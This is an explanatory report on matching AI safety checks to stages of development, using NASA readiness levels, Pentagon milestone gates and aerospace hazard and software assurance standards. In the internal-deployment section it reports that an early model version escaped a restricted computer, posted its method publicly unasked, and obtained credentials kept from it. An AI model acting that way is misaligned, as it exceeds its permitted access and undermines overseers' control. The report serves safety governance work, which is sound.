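# Tying AI safety requirements to stages of development maturity

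## Readiness levels, gates and the stages of AI development

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate how far engineers have demonstrated a technology, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle observed) to 9 (a system proven in operation). NASA devised the scale for its own projects. Space and defence agencies use it alongside gates, which are reviews that a project must pass before entering its next stage. Together, the scale and the gates let engineers match their tests to the state of the work, so that a rough laboratory model has to meet different requirements from a finished spacecraft.

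AI developers face a similar problem of timing. Suppose a team has trained a large language model but not yet released it outside the company. The team could check whether the model helps people make weapons, damages the computers it works on, or gives poor answers to users in distress. It must decide which of these checks are required now and which can wait. Doing them all now would be slow, and some testing would be impossible because the safeguards to be tested do not exist yet. Leaving them all until release would be worse, because a model can do harm inside the company that built it.

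### The nine levels

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first version of the scale in 1974, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. It had seven levels, which went without formal definitions until 1989. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, set out the nine-level version in a white paper, and the definitions now in force, those of NASA (2023) in its systems engineering requirements, stay close to that wording. In plain terms the levels are these:

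| Level | What exists | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Scientific research |
| 2 | An idea for applying them, still speculative | On paper |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Analysis and laboratory experiments |
| 4 | Components joined in rough form (a "breadboard") | Laboratory |
| 5 | Components with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
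| 6 | Prototype of the system or a subsystem | Relevant environment |
| 7 | Prototype at or near full scale | Operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system | Qualification tests for its intended use |
| 9 | The finished system | A real mission |

A relevant environment is a set of test conditions that reproduces the most important stresses of real use. NASA defines it as the part of the operational environment that engineers need to demonstrate the critical risks. For a new solar panel, a vacuum chamber with simulated sunlight may be enough. Mankins also describes a liquid-droplet radiator that would have to be tested in space, because whether it works depends on how it behaves in weightlessness.

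The Lander Vision System, a camera and computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars, went through most of the levels on this scale. During the descent it photographs the ground, matches the pictures to a stored map and works out the rover's position, so that the rover can steer around known hazards. NASA's *The Perseverance of Testing* does not assign levels to the stages of the system's development, but they fit the definitions fairly well. The early laboratory tests and simulated descents correspond to level 4, and helicopter flights over varied terrain to about level 5. A helicopter does not descend like a lander, so in 2014 the team flew the system twice on Xombie, a small rocket that takes off and lands vertically. According to JPL's *Successful Test Flights for Mars Landing Technology*, the rocket's fast descents at low altitude came close to Martian conditions. The Mars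 mission accepted the technology because of those flights, which correspond to about level 6. The mission team then built the final version, flew a copy of it over Death Valley in 2019 as a last check (level 8), and used it in the landing of 18 February 2021 (level 9). The system seems to have skipped level 7, since nobody sent a prototype to Mars first. Mankins allows this for technologies that are not both critical and risky.

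A readiness level applies to one version of a technology. When an engineer proposes a major improvement to a fuel cell at level 9, the old design keeps its level and the new one starts again. It is less clear how far back the new design starts. NASA's popular account puts it at level 1, while Mankins has upgrades start over "at the appropriate level". The difference is small for spacecraft, but it accounts for much of the difficulty in applying readiness levels to software that is replaced every few months.

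### Gates and their criteria

A readiness level is only a description, so a project can continue regardless of its level unless somebody has the power to stop it. Gates provide that power. Each gate has entrance criteria, which the project must meet before the review can start, and success criteria, which it must meet to pass. For example, to enter one of the reviews in NASA's requirements, a program must have identified its top risks and a strategy for reducing each. It passes only if the identified risks are complete and the strategies look reasonable. A team can therefore meet the entrance criteria and still fail because the reviewers notice a risk it missed.

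DAU's *Stage-Gate Process*, a teaching page from the US Defense Acquisition University, gives four possible outcomes for a gate review. The project can move on (go), stop for good (kill), wait (hold), or repeat some of its work and come back (recycle). Whatever the outcome, the reviewers must also give the team a path forward, with a date and a list of what to bring to the next gate.

### The stages of a frontier model

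A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of such systems into six often overlapping stages, from collecting data to updating the product after release. A slightly different division, which splits deployment by who can use the model, is more useful for timing safety checks. Its stages are pretraining, post-training, internal deployment, limited release, general release and later updates.

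In pretraining, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialised for any task. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through worked examples and rewards for desirable outputs. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, which produces a series of snapshots. A reviewer therefore has to check which snapshot each test result applies to.

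Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Some models may only ever be used internally, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. Few people can use the model at this stage, but it may have extensive access itself, including to the company's code and credentials. Outsiders see little of this use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the US regulator before and during testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent".

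A year later, Anthropic had put a gate there, which it describes in the April 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Before the model could work in the company's internal coding tools, a team spent 24 hours running about a dozen quick assessments, and research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation. The team found no evidence that the model had coherent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's, and internal use began on 24 February. The worst behaviour came to light only afterwards. In one test, an early version broke out of a restricted computer, as the tester had asked, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic concluded that the 24 hours had included too few of the long working sessions in which such behaviour occurs. The gate was in the right place, but the test environment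 was not relevant enough in the sense described in the previous section.

Anthropic then limited the release of Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity, because testing had shown that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It released the next model in the line for general use on 9 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Later updates brought Fable 5.1 to the public by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In the system card for that update, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

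All of this took a little over six months from Mythos Preview's first internal use. By comparison, the Lander Vision System went through more than six years of field tests, and a NASA manager called a quieter jet nozzle's progress "almost meteoric" because it moved up the readiness scale in about seven years. A method designed for reviews years apart needs a good deal of adjustment to fit a product line that advances within months.

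Developers of a narrow system, built for one job, can define its requirements before they build it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), which draws on standard process models for machine learning, lists nineteen stages, and the first is to define the problem and the requirements. Later stages can refer back to that definition, and testers can use it to judge whether the system passes. Johnson's slides, *Mars 2020 Lander Vision System* (2021), show how exact the requirements can be. The system had to reduce an initial position error of 3.2 kilometres to about 40 metres within ten seconds, with the sun between 25 and 55 degrees above the horizon and over slopes of less than 15 degrees.

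No such list exists for a frontier model. Its developers train it and then find out what it can do, and for Mythos Preview the findings determined what the product was for. This may partly explain why earlier work for the European Commission found high readiness only in narrow applications, as *RAIL* (2026) notes in its review of readiness scales for machine learning.

### Maturity, capability and hazard

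Maturity is how thoroughly people have shown that a system works. Capability is what the system can do. Hazard is the harm it can cause, and hazard severity is how bad that harm would be if a given failure happened, regardless of how likely the failure is. Everyday talk of an "advanced" system conflates maturity, capability and hazard.

*Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, describes readiness levels as levels of technical maturity based on demonstrations. Their purpose is largely managerial. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) warns that immature technologies have caused delays and cost increases. The levels do not measure how much damage a technology could do.

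By the evening of its landing, the Lander Vision System had reached the top of the readiness scale. It could do only one thing, over one patch of Mars, in a certain light. Its designers had connected it so that a fault would not disrupt the rest of the landing system, and the rover could still land without it, though at greater risk among the cliffs and dunes. The worst outcome was the loss of a rover. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had no operating record on its first day of internal use, but it was among the most capable models anyone had built, and early versions had obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. If the safety evidence required depended only on maturity and rose with it, the vision system would have needed the most and the model the least.

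A model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. In Anthropic's tests of what models are inclined to do, every version of Mythos Preview was less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the added danger to the model's greater capability and the new uses that came with it. The danger can also change while the underlying model stays the same. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

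A more basic mismatch is that NASA defines risk as the potential for performance shortfalls against stated requirements. That suits spacecraft, where the danger is mostly that something won't work. But a model that writes a working attack on a hospital's computers is dangerous without any performance shortfall. For such abilities, the successful demonstration that would raise a technology's readiness level is also evidence of hazard, and it calls for more caution about the next stage.

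### What a designer has to decide

Tying safety checks to stages of development first requires choosing a scale of maturity. NASA's nine technology readiness levels suit a component with a known function. When applied to a general-purpose model, they don't measure hazard, so that has to be measured separately.

The next choice is the review trigger, the event or measurement that makes a safety review due. It can be a change of stage, such as the start of internal use, or a sign of new capability. Anthropic's 24-hour review used both triggers. The company had started using earlier models internally as soon as staff judged a snapshot ready, and it added the review when results during training suggested that a new model was unusually strong.

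The designer then has to assign checks to stages. A sensible rule is that each check should come before the first stage at which the harm it looks for could occur. Under that rule, the team with the half-finished model has to test how it behaves with access to company systems before using it internally. Tests of how it treats users in distress can wait until there are such users. Anthropic similarly considered tests of user wellbeing less relevant to the limited release of Mythos Preview, though it ran them anyway and put the results in an appendix. Rules written by governments and other bodies tend to focus on later stages. MIT researchers used a language model to sort a collection of governance documents by stage and found that the documents mention risks most often at deployment and during operation, and less often at data collection.

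The designer must also say what evidence counts, including what a relevant environment is for a system whose worst behaviour appears in long, unscripted work. Someone must also have the authority to decide. At Anthropic, research leaders lifted the block on internal use of the company's own model. NASA, by contrast, gives part of the oversight to engineers who are not funded by the project under review.

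## How NASA and the Pentagon run a gated review

Reviewers need to know how mature a project's technology is before they decide whether the project should pass a gate. US agencies find this out through technology readiness assessments, which the Pentagon and NASA have used since the 1990s. When GAO wrote its guide to these assessments, with help from more than 180 experts, few other agencies had their own instructions, and some had begun to question whether the assessments were worth doing. Assessors rate the maturity of technologies and identify gaps in the evidence for it. They do not measure the project's overall risk or decide whether it continues.

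### The five steps of an assessment

The five steps in GAO's guide are to prepare a plan and choose a team, identify the critical technologies, assess them, write the report, and use the findings. Suppose, for example, that the Air Force wants a surveillance drone whose radar can run continuously at high altitude. The airframe and the radio are already in service, and the radar has flown on a larger aircraft. A contractor has designed a new lightweight cooling unit for the radar.

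The plan sets out the purpose of the assessment, the definitions of the levels and the kinds of evidence the team will accept. The team should consist of experts who have no stake in whether the program survives. This is hard to arrange because the people who know the cooler best are the engineers who designed it. Independent assessments are expensive, and GAO's experts would reserve them for major decisions. Between those decisions, project managers can run cheaper self-assessments. If they do so carefully, the officials at the gate may only have to validate the existing evidence.

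The team then goes through the system part by part to find its critical technologies. Under GAO's definition, a technology is critical if the system needs it to meet requirements within the planned cost and schedule, and if it is new or used in a new way. The cooler qualifies. So does the radar, although it is a proven design, because it will now work in thinner air and with more vibration. The radio does not, because it will do its old job in its old conditions. Mistakes at this step are hard to recover from, since a technology left off the list never gets a rating. The step is also hard to apply to a frontier model, because the model's abilities do not sit in separate parts that a team could list.

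The team rates each critical technology by comparing its test results with the definitions of the levels. The contractor has run the cooler in a chamber that reproduces the cold, thin air and vibration of flight, so the program manager claims TRL 6. The chamber was a relevant environment, but the unit tested was a bench assembly weighing three times as much as the one that will fly. TRL 6 requires a prototype close to the final design in performance, weight and volume, so the team rates the cooler at 5. It rates the radar at 6 because a prototype has passed tests in a relevant environment. The team also records who ran the tests, how the conditions differed from real use and what went wrong.

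The report gives the evidence for each rating so that an outsider can check it. The program manager can add a written response. Senior officials then use the findings at the gate. Cost estimators and schedulers also need them, because a budget that assumes a finished cooler is wrong if the cooler is at level 5.

When a technology falls short, the program writes a technology maturation plan. For the cooler, the plan would state the current and target levels and list the work needed to get from one to the other: building a unit at flight weight, running it in the chamber with the real radar as its heat source, and repeating the vibration tests. Each task needs a cost, a date and a result that would count as success. The plan should also name a fallback, such as an older and heavier cooler, and the date by which the program must switch to it if the tests go badly. Without that date, the program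 tends to lose the fallback, because the rest of the design soon has no room for it. A reviewer who lets a project through based on a maturation plan is accepting a promise of evidence, so somebody has to check later that the program produced it.

### NASA's reviews and decision points

NASA separates the technical review of a project from the decision on whether it may proceed. Life-cycle reviews examine the work at fixed points. At key decision points, labeled A to F, a senior official decides whether the project may enter its next phase.

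| Phase | Main reviews | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-A: concept studies | Mission concept review | A |
| A: concept and technology development | System requirements review; mission or system definition review | B |
| B: preliminary design and completion of new technology | Preliminary design review | C |
| C: final design and fabrication | Critical design review; system integration review | D |
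| D: assembly, testing and launch | Operational readiness review; flight or mission readiness review | E, before launch |
| E: operations | Reviews after launch and before critical events; decommissioning review | F |
| F: closeout | Disposal readiness review | None |

The preliminary design review comes near the end of Phase B, when the team has a design but has not yet committed to detailed drawings and flight hardware. Before it can start, the project must have dealt with the requests from the previous review or have a plan for dealing with the rest. The technical team, the project manager and the chair of the review must have agreed on the agenda and the success criteria. The reviewers must also have the documents, including preliminary specifications, definitions of the interfaces between parts, safety analyses and an assessment of how mature the technology is.

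NASA's current requirements say that the project must settle its plans for integration, verification and validation by this review. The previous version required the results of verification and validation but set no deadline for the plan, so a team could in principle have chosen its tests after seeing how the design turned out. An AI developer could be similarly tempted to choose the pass mark for a dangerous-capability test after running it.

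To pass the review, the project must show that its main requirements are final and clearly stated, and that the preliminary design should meet them at an acceptable level of risk. It must have adequate technical margins, for example in mass and power, and the resources to manage the risks it has identified. Any new technology must be mature enough, which for NASA generally means TRL 6, or the project must be maintaining a viable backup. Reviewers judge what counts as "adequate" or "acceptable", so the choice of reviewers matters.

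For larger projects, the reviewers form a standing review board. Its members come from outside the project, and NASA checks them for conflicts of interest. The board is "standing" because it follows the project from one review to the next, so members can notice when an earlier problem returns under another name. It reviews management, cost, schedule and resources as well as the design, and the project responds to its findings.

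The board advises but has no vote. For the largest and most important projects, NASA's associate administrator, the agency's most senior civil servant, makes the decision. For other projects, it is usually made by the head of the mission directorate that runs the project. In addition to the usual outcomes of a gate, the deciding official can approve the next phase with conditions. The official then signs a memorandum recording the decision. Key decision point C is the most important because NASA commits to a cost and a launch date there.

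### Milestone B and the relevant environment

The nearest Pentagon equivalent is Milestone B, where an official called the milestone decision authority approves a major weapons program's entry into engineering and manufacturing development. Before then, the program mainly works to reduce technical risk. Afterwards, contractors develop the complete system, and mistakes become much more expensive to correct.

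MITRE's *TMaF Overview* (2025), a guide to moving new technology into military programs, gives the usual rule that critical technologies should have reached at least TRL 6 by Milestone B. GAO also sets TRL 6 as the minimum for starting product development, but prefers TRL 7. The statute, in *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, contains no readiness level and refers only to demonstration "in a relevant environment". The drone's cooler has arguably had such a demonstration, since TRL 5 also involves a relevant environment. Only the readiness scale requires a realistic prototype, so an official who relied on the statute's wording alone could let the cooler through.

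In January 2006, Congress enacted the Milestone B requirements as a certification that the official had to make. In 2009, it required the official to base the finding about technology on an independent review. The official could waive the requirements to meet critical national security objectives, but a program with a waiver had to carry a prominent notice in its budget documents. The official could not delegate the certification or the power to waive the requirements.

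In December 2024 Congress replaced the certification with a weaker duty. The official now has to confirm that a list of factors, including demonstration in a relevant environment, "were considered". Congress also removed the waiver, the budget notices and the ban on delegation, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Major defense acquisition programs*. Previously, a program with an immature technology would have needed a waiver that Congress could see. It can now pass without one, because the official only has to consider whether the technology has been demonstrated.

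Some safeguards remain. The official must ensure that there is enough information to justify development, sign a written record and send it to the congressional defence committees within 15 days. The program manager must report any change that undermines the basis for the decision, and the official can then rescind the approval. Another section of the U.S. Code still requires an independent technical risk assessment before Milestone B, which must identify critical technologies that have not been successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. An official who approved the drone would probably have a document identifying the cooler as a problem. But Congress dropped the requirement for a similar assessment at Milestone A, the earlier gate, when acting on a warning would have cost less.

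A further amendment in December 2025 removed the item requiring a joint military council to complete its work on the program's requirements, but did not change the technology factor. The April 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs* still lists demonstration in a relevant environment.

The larger changes since then have come from the Pentagon itself. In November 2025 it published its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* under its new name, the U.S. Department of War. The strategy commits the department to looking for ways to hold fewer milestone and gate reviews, and to taking more risk for the sake of speed. It also calls for rigorous technology readiness assessments and better maturation plans. These aims are compatible if officials use the assessments to decide where to take risks, but an assessment has less effect when there are fewer reviews at which it can stop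 a program.

The strategy also changes who oversees the technical experts who certify that designs are safe and suitable. The program leaders they support will now supervise and rate them. The department argues that some experts who lacked sufficient knowledge have caused delays and cost overruns, and that closer ties to the program will produce better-balanced judgements. NASA draws the opposite conclusion and funds its engineers separately. Its principle is that projects may trade technical risk against budget and schedule only as a deliberate decision.

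Authority has also moved downwards. The Air Force redesignated the executives who oversee its groups of weapons programs as portfolio acquisition executives from 4 July 2026, and the memorandum making this change delegated milestone decision authority, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026). The Air Force says it is decentralising authority to deliver equipment faster. The written rules have changed unevenly. DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records a new requirements process in January 2026 and a revised framework instruction in April, but lists no update to the instruction for major programs since November 2021.

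### When a component arrives at level 5

Suppose the drone reaches Milestone B with its cooler still at TRL 5. GAO gives the program manager three options: use a mature alternative, ask the users to modify the requirement, or keep maturing the technology. A program built in increments can also start with an older part and add the new one later. Since 2024, the official has also been able to approve the program as it stands and let the contractor finish the cooler during development. The invented figures below show how the costs differ.

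| Option | Cost | Delay | What the Air Force gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the program and mature the cooler | $90 million: $30 million for tests and $60 million to keep the team together | 12 months | A year of service |
| Use the older cooler | $10 million | None | Two hours of flight, because of the extra weight |
| Relax the requirement, so that air cooling is enough | Little | A few weeks of negotiation | Continuous use of the radar |
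| Start with the older cooler and fit the new one later | $10 million now, $50 million for refitting | None for the first drones | Flight time in the first batch |
| Approve the program and mature the cooler during development | $30 million if the cooler works, $430 million if it fails | None if it works, two years if it fails | The chance to find out before committing |

The $430 million covers the tests and a redesign of the airframe, which the contractor has already built around the new unit. If the cooler fails while the program is on hold, the program has spent $90 million and needs only another $10 million to adopt the older unit. On these figures, approving the program now costs less on average than waiting if the chance of failure is below about 15%, and more if it is above that.

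The comparison changes if the manager cares mainly about time. Holding the program delays it by a year either way, while going ahead delays it by two years only if the cooler fails. Going ahead is therefore faster on average unless the chance of failure is above 50%. If the chance is between 15% and 50%, a manager judged on speed would go ahead, while one judged on cost would hold the program. AI developers competing over release dates face a similar choice, but some of the losses from a failure would fall on people outside the company.

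### The evidence on cost and delay

GAO bases its case for waiting largely on comparisons between programs that started with mature technology and programs that started with immature technology. Its best-known comparison, from 1999, covers two Army weapons and two commercial products, and GAO included it again in the 2020 guide.

| Product | Least mature listed technology at launch | Cost growth | Delay |
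|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | TRL 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant Anti-Armor submunition | TRL 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | TRL 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | TRL 8 | None | None |

The contrast is striking, but it is based on only four products, and a combat helicopter differs from a car in many ways besides the maturity of its parts. GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006) made a broader comparison and found that research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% in programs that began with immature technologies, against 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2008) found a similar relationship between low readiness and schedule slips in data from past NASA programs.

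The usual cautionary example is the Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of vehicles, drones and sensors to be linked by a new network. The Army began developing it in 2003, when about three quarters of its critical technologies were immature. In 2008 GAO found that only two of the 44 critical technologies had reached the maturity GAO thought the program should have shown at the start. By then the estimated cost had risen from about $91 billion to about $160 billion. The Pentagon cancelled the program in 2009, partly because the technology was immature. Defense Secretary Robert Gates also objected that the design of the vehicles did not reflect the lessons of fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

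These figures probably overstate what a gate can save. Ambitious programs tend to have other problems besides immature technology, such as shifting requirements, and a gate removes only some of them. The figures also favour programs that wait, because GAO measures growth from the start of development. If a program spends three years maturing its technology beforehand, those years do not count as delay. Even so, the gap between 34.9% and 4.8% is large enough that a good part of it is probably real.

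The more serious limitation for AI safety is that all of this evidence concerns cost and delay. GAO's figures are not enough to show that gates prevent harm, and some accidents have followed approved reviews.

### Known faults and attempted remedies

The levels are ordinal numbers, so they show order but not distance. Moving from 3 to 4 may take a month in a laboratory, while moving from 6 to 7 may require an aircraft. Averaging the levels is therefore meaningless. The drone's parts are at levels 5, 6, 9 and 9. Their average of 7.25 suggests that the drone is ready, but it cannot do its job until the part at level 5 works. The simplest remedy is to report the lowest level along with the evidence for it.

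Scoring also tends to be optimistic. GAO traced the troubles of many programs to overly optimistic assumptions about maturing a technology. The levels allow this because somebody has to judge whether a test environment was relevant and whether a prototype was close enough to the final design. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), which drew on interviews with users at seven organisations, lists the validity of the assessments among the main areas of difficulty. An independent team and a written record of how the test differed from real use both help, but the scores still depend on judgement.

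Two proven parts can also fail when engineers connect them. Brian Sauser and colleagues at the Stevens Institute of Technology therefore developed integration readiness levels, which rate each connection on a scale from 1 to 9, and combined them with TRLs into a system readiness level. To calculate it, they divide all the levels by nine. For each part, they multiply the readiness of every part it connects to by the readiness of that connection, count the part's own link to itself as 1, and take the average. The score for the system is the average over its parts. For two parts with the same TRL, this comes to:

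SRL = (TRL ÷ 9) × (1 + IRL ÷ 9) ÷ 2

If the radar and the cooler have each reached TRL 9 in other aircraft, but engineers have only described how the two would interact (integration level 2), the system scores 0.61. If both are prototypes at TRL 6, but engineers have verified and validated the connection between them (integration level 7), the system scores 0.59. The formula ranks the untested combination slightly higher, but there is no good reason to trust this ranking, because the formula multiplies and averages numbers that don't measure quantities. Kujawski (2013) makes a broader case against such calculations in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*. The Pentagon's 2025 strategy avoids the problem by reporting an integration level beside the TRL of each critical technology and leaving the reader to weigh the two.

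A readiness level also doesn't measure how hard the next step will be. Two coolers at level 5 get the same rating even if one needs only a lighter casing and the other needs a material that nobody has made yet. The choice at Milestone B depended on the chance of failure, which a TRL doesn't measure. In 1998 Mankins proposed a companion scale that rates the difficulty of the remaining research, from work that is almost certain to succeed to work that needs a breakthrough. That rating is a forecast, so reviewers can't check it against test results as they can a TRL.

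Other scales cover what the TRL leaves out. The ten manufacturing readiness levels rate whether a factory could make the product reliably. The Pentagon adopted human readiness levels in August 2025 because it had no measure of how well a technology suited the people who would use it, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). An account in Defense Acquisition (2025), a Pentagon magazine, describes how one office found that technologies with high scores for both technology and manufacturing could still lack a funded requirement or be impractical for troops to use. MITRE's further checks for this problem include whether the manager of the receiving program has approved the technical goals and put the technology in the program's plans.

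## How aerospace decides what safety evidence is due, and when

None of these scales rates how much harm a failure could do. Aerospace engineers assess harm separately through hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong, rate each possibility and record what they have done about it. In a simple account, a project's stage determines when safety evidence is due, hazard severity determines how much, and a TRL determines neither. The military and civil rules mostly support that account, but they also make the amount of evidence depend on how much control the software has, which matters a good deal for AI.

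### Rating one hazard

US military programs follow MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense published as *System Safety* (2012). AcqNotes' unofficial guide, *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, dates the current text to September 2023. DeLuca (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that the Air Force would prepare a new revision if the group recommended one. *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* in EverySpec, an online library of military standards, still lists revision E as active.

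The standard has four severity categories. In the 2012 edition, a catastrophic accident is one that could cause a death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cost someone a day's work, or at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible. There are environmental criteria too. Engineers combine the severity with the probability of the accident over the life of one item, such as a single aircraft, and read the risk from a matrix:

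| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (happens often) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (several times) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (at some point) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (unlikely but possible) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (can be assumed not to happen) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

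A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that the designers have removed altogether. Short of that, a catastrophic hazard never rates below medium.

Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, someone with the right authority must accept each risk before a program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. The risk level determines who that is. High risks go to the service's acquisition executive, serious ones to the program executive officer, and medium and low ones to the program manager. Representatives of the system's users must also agree to any high or serious risk.

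Suppose the new cooler on the surveillance drone in the previous section pumps a flammable fluid. A leak onto hot electronics could start a fire and bring the drone down on a house, so the hazard is catastrophic. The engineers estimate from records of similar pumps that the chance of this is 1 in 500 over the life of each drone. That falls within the example range for "occasional" in an appendix to the standard, which is 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A catastrophic hazard with an occasional probability is a high risk, which only the acquisition executive could accept.

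The engineers should first try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they should change the design to reduce the risk, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and rely on procedures and training last. Suppose a fluid that doesn't burn would eliminate the fire but cools too poorly, so the team adds a sensor that detects leaks and shuts down the pump and the radar. The team now estimates the chance at 1 in 5,000, which is classed as remote. The risk falls to serious, and the decision moves down to the program executive officer. The severity stays the same because a burning drone is still just as dangerous.

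The rating is coarse. In the example figures, "remote" runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, so the team could make the fire another hundred times less likely without changing the rating. The estimate is also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that the chance is below 1 in 5,000, the contractor would have to run about 15,000 drone lifetimes without a fire. In practice engineers test the parts and calculate the rest, which works only if they are right about how the parts fail together. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis, proposes using the effectiveness of the mitigations in place of probability. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says the standard gives little guidance on which mitigations each level of risk calls for.

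A program manager who wants to avoid a meeting with the acquisition executive has a reason to rate hazards low, so the standard requires formal approval for any change to its definitions. Under guidance from the U.S. Air Force (2014), programs may add numbers to the probability levels but may not alter the severity categories. That seems right, because people can agree more easily on whether an accident could kill someone than on whether it will happen once in 500 lifetimes or once in 5,000.

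### Software and the control it has

Probability is even harder to estimate for software. Code doesn't wear out, and its faults may appear only in situations that nobody has tried, so the failure record of older programs says little about a new one. The standard instead rates how much control the software has. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, notes that this assessment is part of the mandatory process. The control category and the severity together determine how much work the developer owes. For failures that could be catastrophic, the requirements are:

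| Control category | What the software does | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no opportunity for anyone to intervene safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete | The same, without analysis of the code |
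| 4. Influential | Supplies information that people use in decisions | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no bearing on safety | None |

If the worst outcome is only marginal, even autonomous software needs no more than the evidence in the fourth row. If a developer skips required analysis for autonomous software that could fail catastrophically, the program must either pay for that analysis or record a high risk and ask the acquisition executive to accept it. This applies even if nobody has found a fault.

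This part of the standard transfers to AI fairly easily. An AI agent that runs commands on a company's servers without approval would be in the first category if nothing could stop a harmful command in time. The same model would be in the fourth if it only wrote suggestions for an engineer. Giving the model more authority would therefore require more evidence, even though its abilities had not changed. However, the extra evidence includes analysis of design and code, and a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned in training, which engineers can't inspect in the same way.

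### How the analysis deepens

*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) lists the eight elements of the process in order, starting with documenting the approach and ending with accepting the risk and managing it for the rest of the system's life. In a full program, the analysis of the cooler would develop roughly as follows.

| Stage | Analysis | What it adds for the cooler |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Preliminary hazard list, drawn from similar systems | The entry "coolant fire" |
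| Preliminary design | Preliminary hazard analysis, with first ratings and possible controls | Catastrophic and occasional; consider another fluid or a leak sensor |
| Detailed design | Hazard analyses of each subsystem and of the whole system | Whether vibration could crack a joint, and whether the drone can still fly after a shutdown |
| Before testing and use | Analysis of operation and maintenance; verification of the controls; acceptance of the remaining risk | Whether a mechanic could be burned while refilling it; results of leak tests; a signature |
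| Service | Tracking of incidents and review of changes | A new rating if the supplier changes the pump |

NASA has used a similar sequence for experiments carried on the space station. The safety panel meets the developers around the preliminary design review to agree on the hazards and their causes. It meets them again around the critical design review to examine the controls and how the developers will verify them. The last review comes before delivery, when the verification should be complete. The panel follows the same hazard reports throughout.

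The military schedule is less firm than the table suggests, because the separate analyses for each phase are due only if the contract asks for them. If a contract invokes the standard without naming particular tasks, only its definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to EverySpec. The program must still identify its hazards and have someone accept the risks before exposing people to them. That exposure may come well before the last stage, for example on a first test flight near a town.

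Raising the cooler's TRL from 5 to 6 would not change the severity of a fire or the date by which someone must accept the risk. The tests that justify the higher level might still help, because running a lighter unit for months in a vibration chamber also provides data on leaks.

### Assurance levels in civil aviation

Civil aviation ties the evidence for software even more closely to severity. Under DO-178C, the standard that regulators in the US and Europe accept for airborne software, developers work out the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. That effect sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must do the checking.

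| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Needing independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only nine more objectives than level C, but the work is much harder. Tests at level C must run every statement in the code. At level B they must also take every branch both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The number of independent checks rises sixfold from level C to level A.

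The US Federal Aviation Administration has traditionally reviewed software at four points: after planning, when about half of the development material exists, during verification, and at the end. A regulator can look less closely at software with a lower severity level, but the order of the reviews stays the same. So in civil aviation, severity affects how closely software is reviewed and the stage of development determines when, as the simple account predicts.

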